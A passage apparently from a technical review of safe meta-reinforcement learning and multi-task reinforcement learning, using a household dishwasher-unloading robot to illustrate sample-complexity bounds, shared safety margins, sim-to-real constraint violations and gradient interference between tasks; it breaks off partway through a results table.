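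With $\gamma=0.9$, $\xi=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the cover needs $\eta=0.0001$. If tasks vary in only one way, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in task distance, 99 percent of them lie in an interval about 0.52 wide. Each reference task covers a width of 0.0002, so the company needs about 2,600 of them. Doubling the standard deviation would raise that to about 5,200, whereas adding a second, independent source of variation would raise it into the millions.

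With the hidden constants set to 1, those 2,600 reference tasks correspond to 26 billion steps in the customer's kitchen. The formula gives a worst-case bound, so it is unsuitable for planning how many steps a robot will need. The ratios in the table are more informative than the totals, but they too describe how the bound grows, and the practice actually needed could grow more slowly. The bound grows a million-fold when the robot has to look twice as far ahead, but few engineers would expect the robot to need a million times as much practice.

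### Whether another method could avoid the cost

An upper bound might be high only because the method is poor. Ni and Kamgarpour address this with a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. For at least one prior, every algorithm needs about that many samples to find a near-optimal, feasible policy.

The proof of the bound uses a hard case in which branching corridors lead to many gates. The tasks are almost identical, except that in each one, one action at a particular gate has a slightly different chance of leaving the agent where it is. All the tasks are equally likely. Checking a gate takes many trials because the difference is so small, and the result gives no information about the other gates. The bound holds even if the algorithm can jump to any state and try any action there, which a real robot can't do.

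This result shows that every algorithm fails to beat the bound on at least one prior, so the tasks a household robot actually meets could still be much easier. It also doesn't confirm the factor of 32, because the hard case is a finite list of equally likely tasks and $C$ is the length of the list. The construction needs about six states for every task, so the environment grows with the number of tasks. That makes it hard to separate the effect of breadth from the effect of environment size, much as it was hard to separate breadth from data quantity in the robot studies.

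In the small experiment that accompanies the theory, an agent crosses a 7-by-7 grid to reach a goal while limiting its time in unsafe cells. The tasks differ only in how often a random move replaces the intended one. The best route is a shortcut between two columns of unsafe cells when random moves are rare, and a detour along the edge when they are frequent. Each step in an unsafe cell counts as 10, and the average discounted total must not exceed 1.5.

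Ni and Kamgarpour compared their method with three others on ten test tasks. One of the three also used knowledge from training tasks, and the other two learned without a training phase. All four methods started from the same cautious policy and stayed within the limit. The new method had about 50 percent less regret than the best of the other three.

So prior experience helped when the tasks varied in one known way. However, the experiment used only one distribution of noise levels and did not test the theory's prediction that a wider spread requires more practice time. Repeating it with narrower and wider distributions would be an easy way to test this.

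### Where pretraining stops helping

A company could also ignore the prior and learn each kitchen from scratch. The best comparable method that Ni and Kamgarpour cite, which also keeps exploration safe, needs on the order of

$$\frac{|S|^2|A|}{\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6}$$

samples, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The margin and the tolerated loss appear in the same way in both denominators, so the comparison comes down to whether $C$ is smaller than $|S|^2|A|/(1-\gamma)$. For a grid with 49 states, four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the threshold is 96,040. If covering each source of variation takes ten reference tasks, a family that varies in four ways needs 10,000 and falls well below the threshold. A family that varies in five ways needs 100,000 and falls just above it. The true crossing point could be elsewhere, because both formulas are upper bounds with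 unknown constants.

The comparison also depends on the loss $\varepsilon$ the company will accept. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a finer cover, which raises $C$ for any prior that varies continuously, while the number of states stays the same. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the bound for learning from scratch becomes the lower of the two.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, proved a related limit for tasks with no safety constraint. They constructed a set of tasks for which even exact knowledge of the prior helps little in the long run. As the number of runs goes to infinity, an algorithm that knows the prior has at least one sixteenth of the regret of one that doesn't, even if the prior is sharply concentrated. The prior contains a fixed amount of information, while the learner's experience of the task keeps growing, so a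 robot that has done ten thousand loads in one kitchen has little to gain from remembering other kitchens.

For safety, the first ten loads matter at least as much as the ten-thousandth, and the results for early loads are more encouraging. Ye and colleagues showed that, for a fixed number of runs $K$, pretraining can reduce regret to about $\sqrt{CK}$, which does not depend on the number of states or actions. The method described above extends theirs to tasks with constraints.

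They also prove that the dependence on $C$ is unavoidable in the worst case, and they give a simple example. A learner faces a row of levers, and a different lever gives the highest reward in each task. Every task is equally likely. However much pretraining the learner has had, it still has to try the levers, which takes longer when there are more of them.

The breadth penalty exists even without a safety requirement, as this harmless example shows, and it also appears outside this family of algorithms. In Amit and Meir's work on supervised learning, where a system learns from labeled examples, the bound on a new task's error grows with the divergence between each training task's solution and the tasks' shared prior.

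Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, make the mechanism especially clear. Their learner plans with a model of how its environment responds to actions. It estimates the model by mixing the average over past tasks, with weight $\alpha$, and its own data from the new task, with weight $1-\alpha$. After many past tasks, the best weight by their calculation is close to

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{\sigma^2 m+1}$$

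where $\sigma$ is the spread of the tasks' dynamics and $m$ is the number of times the learner has observed each action in each state. With 20 observations and a spread of 0.1, the past gets 83 percent of the weight. If the spread is 0.5, it gets 17 percent.

A learner that accounts for the spread of tasks can therefore protect itself by relying more on its own data as the past becomes less relevant. In this theory, a diffuse prior is worse than a concentrated one but no worse than having none, so breadth can at worst waste the pretraining, not make a generalist a worse starting point than an untrained network. This depends on the learner correctly estimating how little its past experience applies, which a fine-tuned robot may not do.

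### What the safety requirement adds

Ni and Kamgarpour also analyzed their method without safe exploration, so the robot uses each candidate at full strength from the start. The main term of the regret bound is then $\sqrt{CK}/(1-\gamma)$, compared with $\sqrt{CK}/((1-\gamma)^2\xi)$ for the safe version. Safe exploration therefore multiplies the term by $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)$, regardless of the number of tasks.

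The largest value $V_c$ can take is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $(1-\gamma)\xi$ is the cautious policy's margin as a fraction of the largest possible margin. If the policy's margin is ten times smaller, the bound on lost reward is ten times larger. The number of runs needed to reach a given accuracy is a hundred times larger, because it scales with the inverse square of the margin.

Breadth may also shrink the margin, in addition to any rise in the covering number. The cautious policy has to be feasible for every task in the family, so adding tasks can reduce the best available margin but can't increase it. For example, a grip gentle enough for ordinary glasses has less room for error once the family includes crystal.

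Switching off safe exploration speeds up adaptation but causes more violations. The bound on total violations over $K$ runs then has a main term of $\sqrt{CK}/(1-\gamma)$, which doubles when the prior's covering number quadruples. For the company, a broader prior means either more practice time or more broken dishes.

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied a setting in which a learner can violate safety constraints while adapting to new tasks. Tasks arrive one after another, and the learner takes $M$ learning steps on each. At each step, it tries to increase the reward if it is within its constraints, or to reduce a violation if it is not. After each task, it adjusts its starting policy for the next.

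They measure how much the tasks differ by how far the best policies lie from a single shared starting policy $\phi$:

$$D^{*2}=\min_{\phi}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_t^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\phi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $\pi_t^*$ is the best policy for task $t$, and $\nu_t^*$ weights the states by how often that policy visits them. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the policies behave identically and grows as $\phi$ gives less probability to the actions that $\pi_t^*$ is likely to take. Khattar and colleagues call $D^*$ "task-similarity", although a larger value means the tasks are less alike.

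In an idealized version, where the learner finds out the best policy after finishing each task, the average violation is at most

$$O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T}+D^{*2}}\right)$$

Experience with more tasks shrinks the first term under the root but not the second. Only taking more steps on each task can offset a large $D^*$. The practical version of the method has the same dependence, with extra terms for errors in estimating the best policies.

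Suppose, for example, that the robot makes a single decision, choosing among $k$ grips, and each grip is best in an equal share of tasks. The best shared starting policy gives every grip a probability of $1/k$, and $D^{*2}$ is $\ln k$. Going from 2 grips to 16 quadruples $D^{*2}$, so with many tasks the bound on violations doubles, and the robot needs four times as many steps per task to bring it back down. If each grip corresponds to one reference task, the covering number rises eightfold.

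A family of tasks can also be broad by one measure and narrow by the other. Kitchens with different dynamics but the same best policy add nothing to $D^*$, whereas the covering number counts them separately if they are more than $\eta$ apart. $D^*$ seems more relevant to a company that cares about what the robot should do. But its guarantee is weaker, because it applies only to the policy the learner ends up with on each task and not to the policies tried along the way. It also holds only on average across tasks, so a kitchen well inside its limit can cancel out another that exceeds it.

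Khattar and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks that differed considerably. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses ice with holes in it, and in Acrobot, it swings up a jointed arm. Their method reached high reward with few constraint violations sooner than the other starting points they tried. In Acrobot, an agent that started from a policy trained on one other task earned high rewards but did not satisfy both constraints. Starting from an average of earlier policies worked poorly even when the tasks were alike, possibly because the policies interfered with one another. Evidently, the way a learner combines its experience matters as well as how varied that experience is.

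### Different tasks that are easy to tell apart

The hardest cases in this theory involve tasks that barely differ. Clearly different tasks can be much easier to adapt to, because the learner can work out which one it faces and then use a policy it already has.

Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this situation for a finite list of tasks that the learner knows in full. They assume that for any two tasks, at least one action in some state has noticeably different results. The learner can therefore keep taking actions that distinguish the tasks until only one remains. Its regret then grows with the logarithm of the number of runs, compared with the square root in ordinary reinforcement learning.

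Mutti and Tamar proved that, under this assumption alone, regret must still grow at least in proportion to the number of tasks. The algorithm they analyze compares tasks in pairs, and its regret bound grows with the square of that number.

More structure helps a lot. For 100 tasks, the squared term is 10,000. If the tasks fall into five recognizable groups of 20, the learner can identify the group first and then the task, and the term drops to $5^2+20^2=425$. If the learner can always easily reach an action that splits the remaining candidates roughly in half, about seven rounds are enough. These figures leave out the other factors in the bounds, including one that grows steeply as the differences between tasks get harder to detect.

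This suggests that handling many different chores may not make the household robot much harder to adapt safely. Stoves, laundry and dishwashers are easy to tell apart, and an instruction to unload the dishwasher rules out most of the prior before the robot moves. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences among dishwashers. A company that makes only dishwasher robots could face nearly the same identification problem as the generalist's maker if its training data included a thousand slightly different racks.

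Mutti and Tamar, however, assume no safety constraint, so their learner can take whichever action is most revealing. That action may be dangerous. In a kitchen, for example, the fastest way to find out whether a glass is fragile is to squeeze it, but a robot that has to satisfy a safety constraint on every attempt can't do that. It would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the glass's weight or appearance, and would take longer to reach the same conclusion. Safety constraints may therefore make it hard to distinguish tasks that would otherwise be easy to tell apart. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest using this kind of structure to reduce the cost of safe adaptation, but they leave it to future work.

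## Securing a safe policy before adaptation begins

A robot that must stay within its safety limit from the first load needs a policy that is already safe in a kitchen it has never seen. The same problem arises outside meta-learning. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, studied a learner that repeatedly chooses one action, such as a grip force, without knowing how reward or safety depends on it. The learner starts from a "safe seed set", a list of actions already known to be safe. It tries these at random and uses the results to estimate the safety of actions it hasn't tried. It then considers only actions whose estimated safety clears the limit after subtracting an allowance for error. Somebody has to supply the seed set, because the learner can't safely take its first action without one.

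A company with a generalist robot can search in simulation for a safe first policy that works across all the training tasks. Whether such a policy exists depends on what those tasks are.

### One policy for every task

Ni and Kamgarpour assume a single policy $\pi$ satisfies $V_c^i(\pi)\geq\xi$ for every task $i$ in the family, with the same positive margin $\xi$. They call this the simultaneous Slater condition. The ordinary Slater condition is weaker because it lets each task have its own safe policy. In their driving example, the simultaneous condition holds if one policy avoids all collisions in every task.

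The best shared margin for a family $F$ is $\xi(F)=\max_\pi\min_{i\in F}V_c^i(\pi)$. If a larger family $F'$ contains all of $F$, then

$$\min_{i\in F'}V_c^i(\pi)\leq\min_{i\in F}V_c^i(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi,$$
$$\text{so}\quad\xi(F')\leq\xi(F).$$

Adding tasks therefore never increases the best shared margin, but it doesn't have to reduce it. In Ni and Kamgarpour's grid experiment, any policy that is safe at the highest level of random movement is also safe at every lower level. They used the best policy for the highest level as their cautious policy, so including the lower levels didn't reduce the margin.

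The margin shrinks when tasks conflict. Suppose a robot has to lift the rack to free it in some dishwashers and press it down in others. The wrong movement breaks glasses. Stopping avoids this but leaves a half-open rack that someone could trip over, so its margin is small.

| Action | Margin if the rack needs lifting | Margin if the rack needs pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1 | −1 |
| Press | −1 | 1 |
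| Stop | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A robot built for one kind of rack has a margin of 1, but a robot that has to handle both kinds and can't tell them apart has a margin of 0.2, because stopping is the only action that is safe in both cases. Choosing at random doesn't help, because lifting and pressing each contribute 1 in one kitchen and −1 in the other. The two margins of any random mixture therefore add up to at most 0.4, so the smaller is at most 0.2.

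The bound on the amount of practice contains the factor $1/\xi^2$, which rises from 1 to 25, while the covering number rises only from 1 to 2. In this example, the conflict between the tasks raises the bound far more than the number of tasks does.

Stopping also isn't safe in every job, such as carrying a pan of hot oil. If stopping had a margin of −0.1 here, no policy would have a positive margin in both kitchens, and safe adaptation could not begin.

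### Telling the robot which task it faces

Suppose the owner types in the dishwasher's model number. The policy can then lift one kind of rack and press the other, and the margin returns to 1 in both kitchens, even though the robot is as broad as before. Breadth had reduced the margin only by creating uncertainty about which task the robot faced.

If nobody enters the model number, the robot has to work out which kind of rack it is handling. Suppose a nudge too weak to break anything indicates the right kind 90 percent of the time, and errors on different nudges are independent. Starting from even odds, one nudge raises the probability of the indicated kind to 90 percent. Two nudges that agree raise it to 98.8 percent, and three raise it to 99.9 percent.

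If the robot believes with probability $b$ that the rack needs lifting, the expected margin of lifting is $b-(1-b)=2b-1$, which exceeds the 0.2 margin of stopping once $b$ passes 0.6. But when the robot lifts at just over 60 percent confidence, it will use the wrong movement nearly 40 percent of the time. If the limit applies to each kitchen separately, the robot should keep nudging.

Li and colleagues build this dependence on belief into training. Their method estimates the probability that a robot will never break its constraint, given the proposed action, the robot's physical state and its belief about the task. If that probability falls below a threshold close to 1, a second policy, trained only to stay safe, chooses the action instead.

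They tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that had to run forward in one task and backward in the other without exceeding a speed limit. It earned competitive rewards with almost no violations. A comparison method that limited only the average cost reduced violations but did not get them close to zero. This is good evidence that a robot can identify its task while staying safe. It provides no evidence about recovering a safety margin that conflicting tasks have reduced, because the two tasks demand opposite movements but share the same speed limit, which a runner can satisfy in both by standing still.

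### Moving from the cautious policy to a better one

A cautious policy that works everywhere will usually earn little reward. Ni and Kamgarpour's method improves on it by mixing it with a candidate policy from training:

$$\pi_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{cautious}}+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{candidate}}$$

Before each run, the robot picks the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and the cautious policy otherwise, and follows its choice until the run ends. The procedure is:

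1. Take the candidate with the highest predicted reward and set $\alpha$ to 0, so that the robot runs only the cautious policy.
2. After each run, compare the average reward and constraint totals with the totals predicted in training.
3. If either differs by more than the allowed error, discard the candidate and return to step 1 with the next one.
4. If both still agree after enough runs, raise $\alpha$ and resume testing.

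The robot can test a candidate without running it, because each candidate belongs to a reference task and training recorded how the cautious policy performs on that task. If the cautious policy performs differently in the real kitchen, the robot can rule out that task and its candidate.

The first increase in $\alpha$ is small. Ignoring errors from the coarseness of the cover, it is

$$\alpha=\frac{\xi}{\xi+2/(1-\gamma)}$$

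With $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of $\xi=1$, the robot uses the candidate in one run out of 21. Even if the candidate has the worst possible constraint total, −10, the average over all runs is $(20\times 1-10)/21\approx 0.48$, which is feasible. With a margin of 0.2, the robot can use the candidate in only one run out of 101. If the tests keep succeeding, $\alpha$ approaches 1 exponentially fast.

The number of runs required before each increase is about

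$$\frac{32\ln(4K/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2v^2}$$

where $K$ is the total number of runs planned, $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of error and $v$ is the predicted margin of the current mixture. For a million planned runs and $\delta=0.001$, the robot would unload about 71,000 dishwashers with the cautious policy before trying its first candidate. With a margin of 0.2, it would need about 1.8 million loads, more than the whole plan. A smaller margin requires a more precise measurement, and making a measurement five times as precise takes 25 times as many runs. The constant 32 comes from a worst-case proof, so an engineer could probably raise $\alpha$ much sooner, but would then lose the guarantee.

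The mixture is also guaranteed to be feasible only on average. On the one run in 21 that uses the candidate, the robot follows an unproven policy from start to finish, and the procedure cannot interrupt the run if it goes badly.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let the robot switch policies during a run. Before each action, the robot adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the robot would take an action with an estimated further cost of 3 but not one with an estimate of 5. As the robot gathers data, its model of the environment improves, its estimates become less pessimistic and it needs the cautious policy less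 often.

This method stayed within the limit throughout learning in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues also ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. The car satisfied the constraint throughout training and, by the end, earned about twice the cautious policy's reward.

The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe under all the dynamics the robot initially considers plausible, and that the true dynamics are among them. This is much like the simultaneous Slater condition, but it covers plausible versions of one environment instead of different tasks. The more versions the robot considers plausible, the harder it is to find a policy that is safe in all of them.

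### Safe on average or safe on every task

Some methods require safety only on average across tasks, so they do not need a policy that is safe everywhere. Khattar and colleagues provide a guarantee of this kind.

Suppose the company sets a cap of one broken dish per hundred loads and tests a policy in 100 kitchens. In 99 of them, the robot breaks half a dish per hundred loads. In the last one, it breaks 30. The average is

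$$\frac{99\times 0.5+30}{100}=0.795,$$

which is within the cap, although the last household loses dishes at 30 times the permitted rate. If the company had tested only ten kitchens, including the dangerous one, the average would have been 3.45, and the policy would have failed. Adding more kitchens like the safe ones brings the average within the cap once there are 59 in total.

Adding easy tasks can therefore make an average constraint easier to satisfy without making the dangerous task any safer. A company that reports an average could make its robot look safer just by adding easy kitchens to its list. A constraint on every task, however, can only get harder to satisfy as the family grows.

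Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, train a starting policy to maximize the average reward after adaptation while satisfying the constraint on every task. Each training step, as Ni and Kamgarpour describe it, finds the task with the largest violation and adjusts the policy to reduce it. In the example above, training would reduce breakages in the kitchen with 30 until another kitchen had the largest violation. If even one kitchen had no safe policy, it would be impossible to satisfy the constraint on every task.

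Xu and Zhu then adapt the starting policy in steps, computing each step with an explicit formula. They prove that the policy after each step is still safe and earns at least as much reward as the starting policy.

Their theorem also shows how the guarantee weakens as tasks become more varied. Let $R$ measure how spread out the tasks are. If the method enforces the safety limit strictly, the theorem compares its reward only with that of policies that stay inside the limit by a margin proportional to $R/(1-\gamma)^2$. Comparing it with the best policy that merely satisfies the limit requires allowing violations of up to the same amount. A developer with a diffuse prior can therefore choose between a weaker guarantee on reward and a weaker one on safety.

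Xu and Zhu tested the method in six simulated environments, three for locomotion and three for collision avoidance. They measured the highest cost on any test task, which is the right measure for a constraint that applies to every task. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports strict compliance with the safety limits, with training up to 70 percent faster and testing up to 50 percent faster than earlier methods.

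These results have two limits. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, the safety proof assumes that the learner knows which task it faces, so it doesn't cover the problem of the two racks. Li and colleagues also left this method and similar ones out of their comparison because they couldn't get the methods to perform satisfactorily with the amount of experience allowed. They suggest that such methods may need more data.

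### When the real task is missing from the prior

If a broad family of training tasks leaves too small a margin, the company could train on a narrower family. But the customer's kitchen may then fall outside that family, and a policy that is safe on every training task might not be safe there.

In Ni and Kamgarpour's analysis, the cautious policy keeps a margin of at least $\xi-L\eta$ on any real task within distance $\eta$ of a reference task. As before, $L$ is 190 at a discount factor of 0.9, so a margin of $\xi=1$ covers only tasks within about 0.005 of the reference. If a firm pull frees a reference rack 95 percent of the time, it must free the real rack between about 94.5 and 95.5 percent of the time. The theorem for the whole adaptation procedure is stricter, requiring $(8L+18)\eta\leq\xi$, which limits the distance to about 0.00065 for the same margin.

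This worst-case bound allows for differences that push the robot toward harm at every step, which most differences between kitchens won't do. A policy could easily remain safe in a kitchen a hundred times farther away, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it. The bound also shows why broadening the family isn't enough on its own. If adding unusual kitchens reduces the shared margin from 1 to 0.2, the distance covered around each reference task shrinks from 0.005 to 0.001.

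A policy that meets a cost limit in a very accurate simulator can still exceed it in reality. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions, each of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. In every simulator, the first action leads there 60 percent of the time and the second 50 percent. In reality, the figures are 70 and 60 percent. The cost limit allows the state to be reached at most 60 percent of the time. Training picks the first action because it earns more and meets the limit in simulation, but in reality that action exceeds the limit. The same failure can occur with arbitrarily small simulator errors. Averaging over more simulators doesn't help, because they all underestimate both probabilities.

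As and colleagues start from domain randomization, which trains a policy in many simulators with randomly varied physics. They add a penalty to the cost of each action:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\, v(s,a)$$

Here $v$ measures how much the simulators' predictions of the next state vary, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy learns to avoid situations that the simulators can't predict reliably, such as when a four-legged robot is about to stumble.

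As and colleagues tested the penalty on a race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The Go1's constraint limited how often its joints came near the ends of their range. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization satisfied the constraints in simulation but badly violated them on both real machines, while the penalized policies satisfied them on both. On the Go1, the penalized policies completed every trial without falling, and a rival method, RAMU, succeeded in about 12 percent. The researchers think RAMU did badly mainly because it trained in a single simulated environment, so that gap may reflect the benefit of varied training as much as that of the penalty.

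The penalty depends on a good choice of $\lambda$. As and colleagues recommend starting with a high value on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost approaches the budget. The first run is safe only if the initial value is high enough. Their theory also assumes that reality is close to the simulated family, which matters because simulators that share a mistake may all make the same wrong predictions.

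They also tried widening the family without a penalty. In a simulated race, they trained a car with throttle settings from 0.4 to 0.6, then widened the range in stages until it ran from 0.1 to 0.9. The car violated its constraint at every width. The test simulator included forces between the tires and the ground that the training simulator left out, and no throttle setting could make up for that omission. A household robot could likewise practice on a thousand racks of varying stiffness and still be unprepared for a wet floor.

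The mixing procedure could detect some kitchens that are missing from the prior, because the cautious policy's results would match none of the reference tasks and the robot would eventually discard every candidate. But this would take many loads, all in a kitchen where nobody had established that the cautious policy was safe.

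## Deciding how many tasks one policy should share

Even when a single policy could do every task safely, training may fail to find it. If one network learns several tasks at once, progress on one can undo progress on another. *CRLoMTL* (2026) uses the standard term "negative transfer" for cases like this, where sharing makes a network worse at one or more tasks. Sharing can also help, as it did for the parity networks that learned a composite task only when they also trained on its components.

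The household robot's maker therefore has to decide how many tasks one policy should handle. It could train one policy for all chores, one for each chore, or one for each model of dishwasher.

### How tasks interfere

Training changes a network's weights in small steps. For each task, the gradient measures how quickly the error rises as each weight increases, so moving the weights in the opposite direction reduces the error. When tasks share weights, the usual method adds their gradients and moves the weights in the direction opposite to the sum.

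Suppose a policy has only two weights and is learning to grip mugs and wine glasses. At some point in training, the gradients are

$$g_{\text{mug}}=(4,\,1),\qquad g_{\text{glass}}=(-2,\,1).$$

Their inner product is $4\times(-2)+1\times 1=-7$. A negative inner product is the usual sign of gradient conflict, because a small step that follows one task's gradient alone makes the other task worse. With a step size of 0.01, training on both tasks changes the weights by $-0.01\times(2,2)=(-0.02,-0.02)$. The errors then change by about

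$$\text{mug: }4(-0.02)+1(-0.02)=-0.10,\qquad \text{glass: }-2(-0.02)+1(-0.02)=+0.02.$$

The total error falls by 0.08, so training appears to be going well, but the robot has become slightly worse at holding wine glasses. Training on glasses alone would have reduced the error on glasses by 0.05.

Unequal reward scales can change which task loses. If the company awards ten times as many points for wine glasses but leaves both tasks the same, the glass gradient becomes $(-20,10)$ and the weights move by $(0.16,-0.11)$. The mug error now rises by 0.53, while the glass error, in its original units, falls by 0.43.

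One remedy is to rescale the gradients to equal length, which makes both errors fall in this example. With two tasks, a small enough step never makes either one worse. With three or more, several tasks with similar gradients can outweigh one whose gradient conflicts with theirs, so balancing becomes less reliable as the company adds tasks. *GoLongRL* (2026) applies a similar correction to language models. It scales each task by how much rewards vary among answers to the same prompt, rather than across all prompts, because variation across prompts also reflects differences in their difficulty.

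Tasks also compete for a network's limited capacity. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained one model on eight Atari games. It quickly mastered Pong, but on Seaquest, which requires much more exploration, its performance improved for a while and then collapsed. At the same time, many of its neurons became inactive, leaving it less able to learn. Pu and colleagues think this happened because easy games' gradients overwhelmed those of hard games and the shared layers failed to maintain varied enough features.

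Adding the game's identity to the model's input helped little on the hard games and didn't prevent the collapse. Entering the dishwasher's model number was enough for the two racks, but identifying the task doesn't stop tasks from interfering with each other when they share weights.

### Adding weights or dividing the tasks

A larger network would solve the problem if capacity were its only cause. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests this on up to 160 simulated control tasks, using recorded data. It compares ordinary shared networks with a network that has a shared core and many "experts", sets of weights that each train on a small group of tasks. A router sets how much each expert contributes. The table gives average scores.

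| Network | Weights at 160 tasks | 10 tasks | 80 tasks | 160 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fully shared | 1.5 million | 82 | 65 | 61 |
| Large, fully shared | 173 million | 88 | 76 | 72 |
| Shared core with experts | 174 million | 89 | 81 | 78 |

The large shared network had over a hundred times as many weights as the small one, yet it scored lower on 160 tasks than the small one did on ten. Most of the decline came before the number of tasks reached 40, and gradient conflict followed a similar pattern.

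Experts helped mainly because each had fewer tasks to learn. With 40 experts for 160 tasks, each handled about four. Dividing the tasks at random worked almost as well as grouping those with similar gradients, scoring 77 compared with 78. But when Kong and colleagues trained all the experts together on every task, the score fell to 67. This is good evidence that the number of tasks per set of weights itself contributed to the difficulty. The study did not measure safety violations, so this evidence applies only to performance.

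### A policy for assembling many parts

An early example from robotics shows how abrupt the decline can be. In *AutoMate*, Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 pairs of parts, each with a plug that a robot arm must insert into a socket. They first trained a specialist for each pair, giving it extra reward for reversing the paths the simulator had used to take the parts apart. The specialists succeeded 81.5 percent of the time on average.

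Tang and colleagues then combined the specialists into one policy, which received a compact description of each part's shape. Training it only to imitate the specialists gave 29 percent success on 20 assemblies. Having the specialists correct its actions raised this to 31 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 53 percent. Adjusting the task difficulty during reinforcement learning brought it to 80 percent. On a real robot, the shared policy succeeded in 84.5 percent of trials, close to the specialists' 86.5 percent.

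They then repeated the procedure with different numbers of assemblies:

| Assemblies in one policy | Approximate success |
|---|---|
| 10 or 20 | 80% |
| 30 | 55% |
| 40 | 30% |
| 50 to 80 | 20% |

All of these tasks fit the description "inserts plugs into sockets", so that description would have been a poor guide to how much one policy could share. The cause of the drop is less clear. *SRSA* (2025) attributes it to the policy's limited capacity, but warns that a larger network might store a separate strategy for each assembly and switch between them. Such a network would do well on familiar parts without learning anything useful for new ones.

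Later work has reduced the drop but not eliminated it. Hansen, Akinola and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models*, used the same 100 assemblies. Their system uses a depth camera on the robot's wrist, learns to predict the results of its actions, and plans with those predictions. One model trained on 90 assemblies succeeded 55 percent of the time on them, compared with 15.6 percent for *AutoMate*'s shared policy on 80 assemblies. The model did equally well on ten assemblies that were left out of its training.

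Specialists trained with the same method averaged 80 percent, so a gap of about 25 points remains. Sharing may not explain the whole gap, because each specialist trained for 2 million steps, whereas the shared model trained for 7 million in total, or about 78,000 per assembly. Training the shared model 25 times longer, to roughly match the specialists' practice on each assembly, would show how much of the gap is due to interference. However, Hansen and colleagues did see performance on familiar assemblies decline slightly as they added more.

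In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained a robot foundation model on between 1 and 144 simulated tasks of picking up objects, always with 200 attempts per task. Training on one task at a time gave slightly better results on the practiced tasks. On new objects, single-task training made the model worse than it was before training, while their best method with many tasks raised its success rate by up to 39 percentage points. A company that knows exactly which dishes its robot will handle could therefore reasonably choose a narrower policy than a company that expects unfamiliar ones.

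### When sharing rescues a task

Training a shared policy can also help a robot learn something it fails to learn alone. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, Spraggett (2025) trained seven simulated humanoid robots to stand up after a fall. They ranged from 48 to 81 centimetres tall and from 2.8 to 7.9 kilograms. A single policy network controlled joints that all seven had in common, and it received no label identifying the robot.

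The best shared policy, trained on six robots, succeeded more than 58 percent of the time on all seven robots and more than 80 percent on four of them. On NUGUS, the tallest, it beat the specialist policy by 61 percentage points because the specialist had failed to learn to stand. Specialists did better on the other six robots, by about 20 points on one, 18 on another and less than 15 on the rest.

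A likely explanation is that NUGUS rarely stood up by chance, so its specialist had few successes to learn from, while the shared policy could learn useful movements from smaller robots. But all the specialists used the same training settings, and one tuned for NUGUS might have learned to stand. In that case, the 61 points overstate the benefit of sharing.

Success also depended on which robots shared a policy. On Wolfgang, a robot left out of training, success rose from 37 percent after training on one other robot to 86 percent after training on four, then dipped slightly with six. Training on three very different robots, with no intermediate ones, gave at most 16 percent success on the robots left out. For the dishwasher company, this suggests adding racks that resemble ones already in the set.

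### Violations in a shared policy

None of these experiments enforced a separate safety constraint, but offline safe reinforcement learning does. It trains a policy on recorded behavior without letting it act, which avoids harm during training but makes it hard to correct mistaken estimates of how much an action would violate the constraint.

Many such methods estimate the future harm from each possible action and choose actions that look safe. The recordings don't cover every action, so some estimates are guesses. Suppose ten actions would each cause 30 units of harm, above a limit of 25, and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 22, so the action it belongs to will usually look safe. If the policy picks that action without a chance to try it, the mistake will go undetected. If the standard deviation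 is 10, the lowest estimate will average about 15.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CDCP* that these errors accumulate when one policy needs cost estimates for several tasks. Their method, also called CDCP, avoids such estimates. It learns to generate action sequences like those in the recordings, given recent observations, a description and short example of the task, a target reward and the remaining cost budget. It also adjusts each task's weight during training so that no task's gradient dominates.

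Guan and colleagues tested it on nine simulated driving tasks, which combined three levels of road difficulty with three traffic densities. The constraint applied to each task separately, with a cost limit of 25. No methods existed for this exact problem, so they adapted five methods from related problems.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Highest cost on a task | Tasks over the limit |
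|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCPQ | −3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
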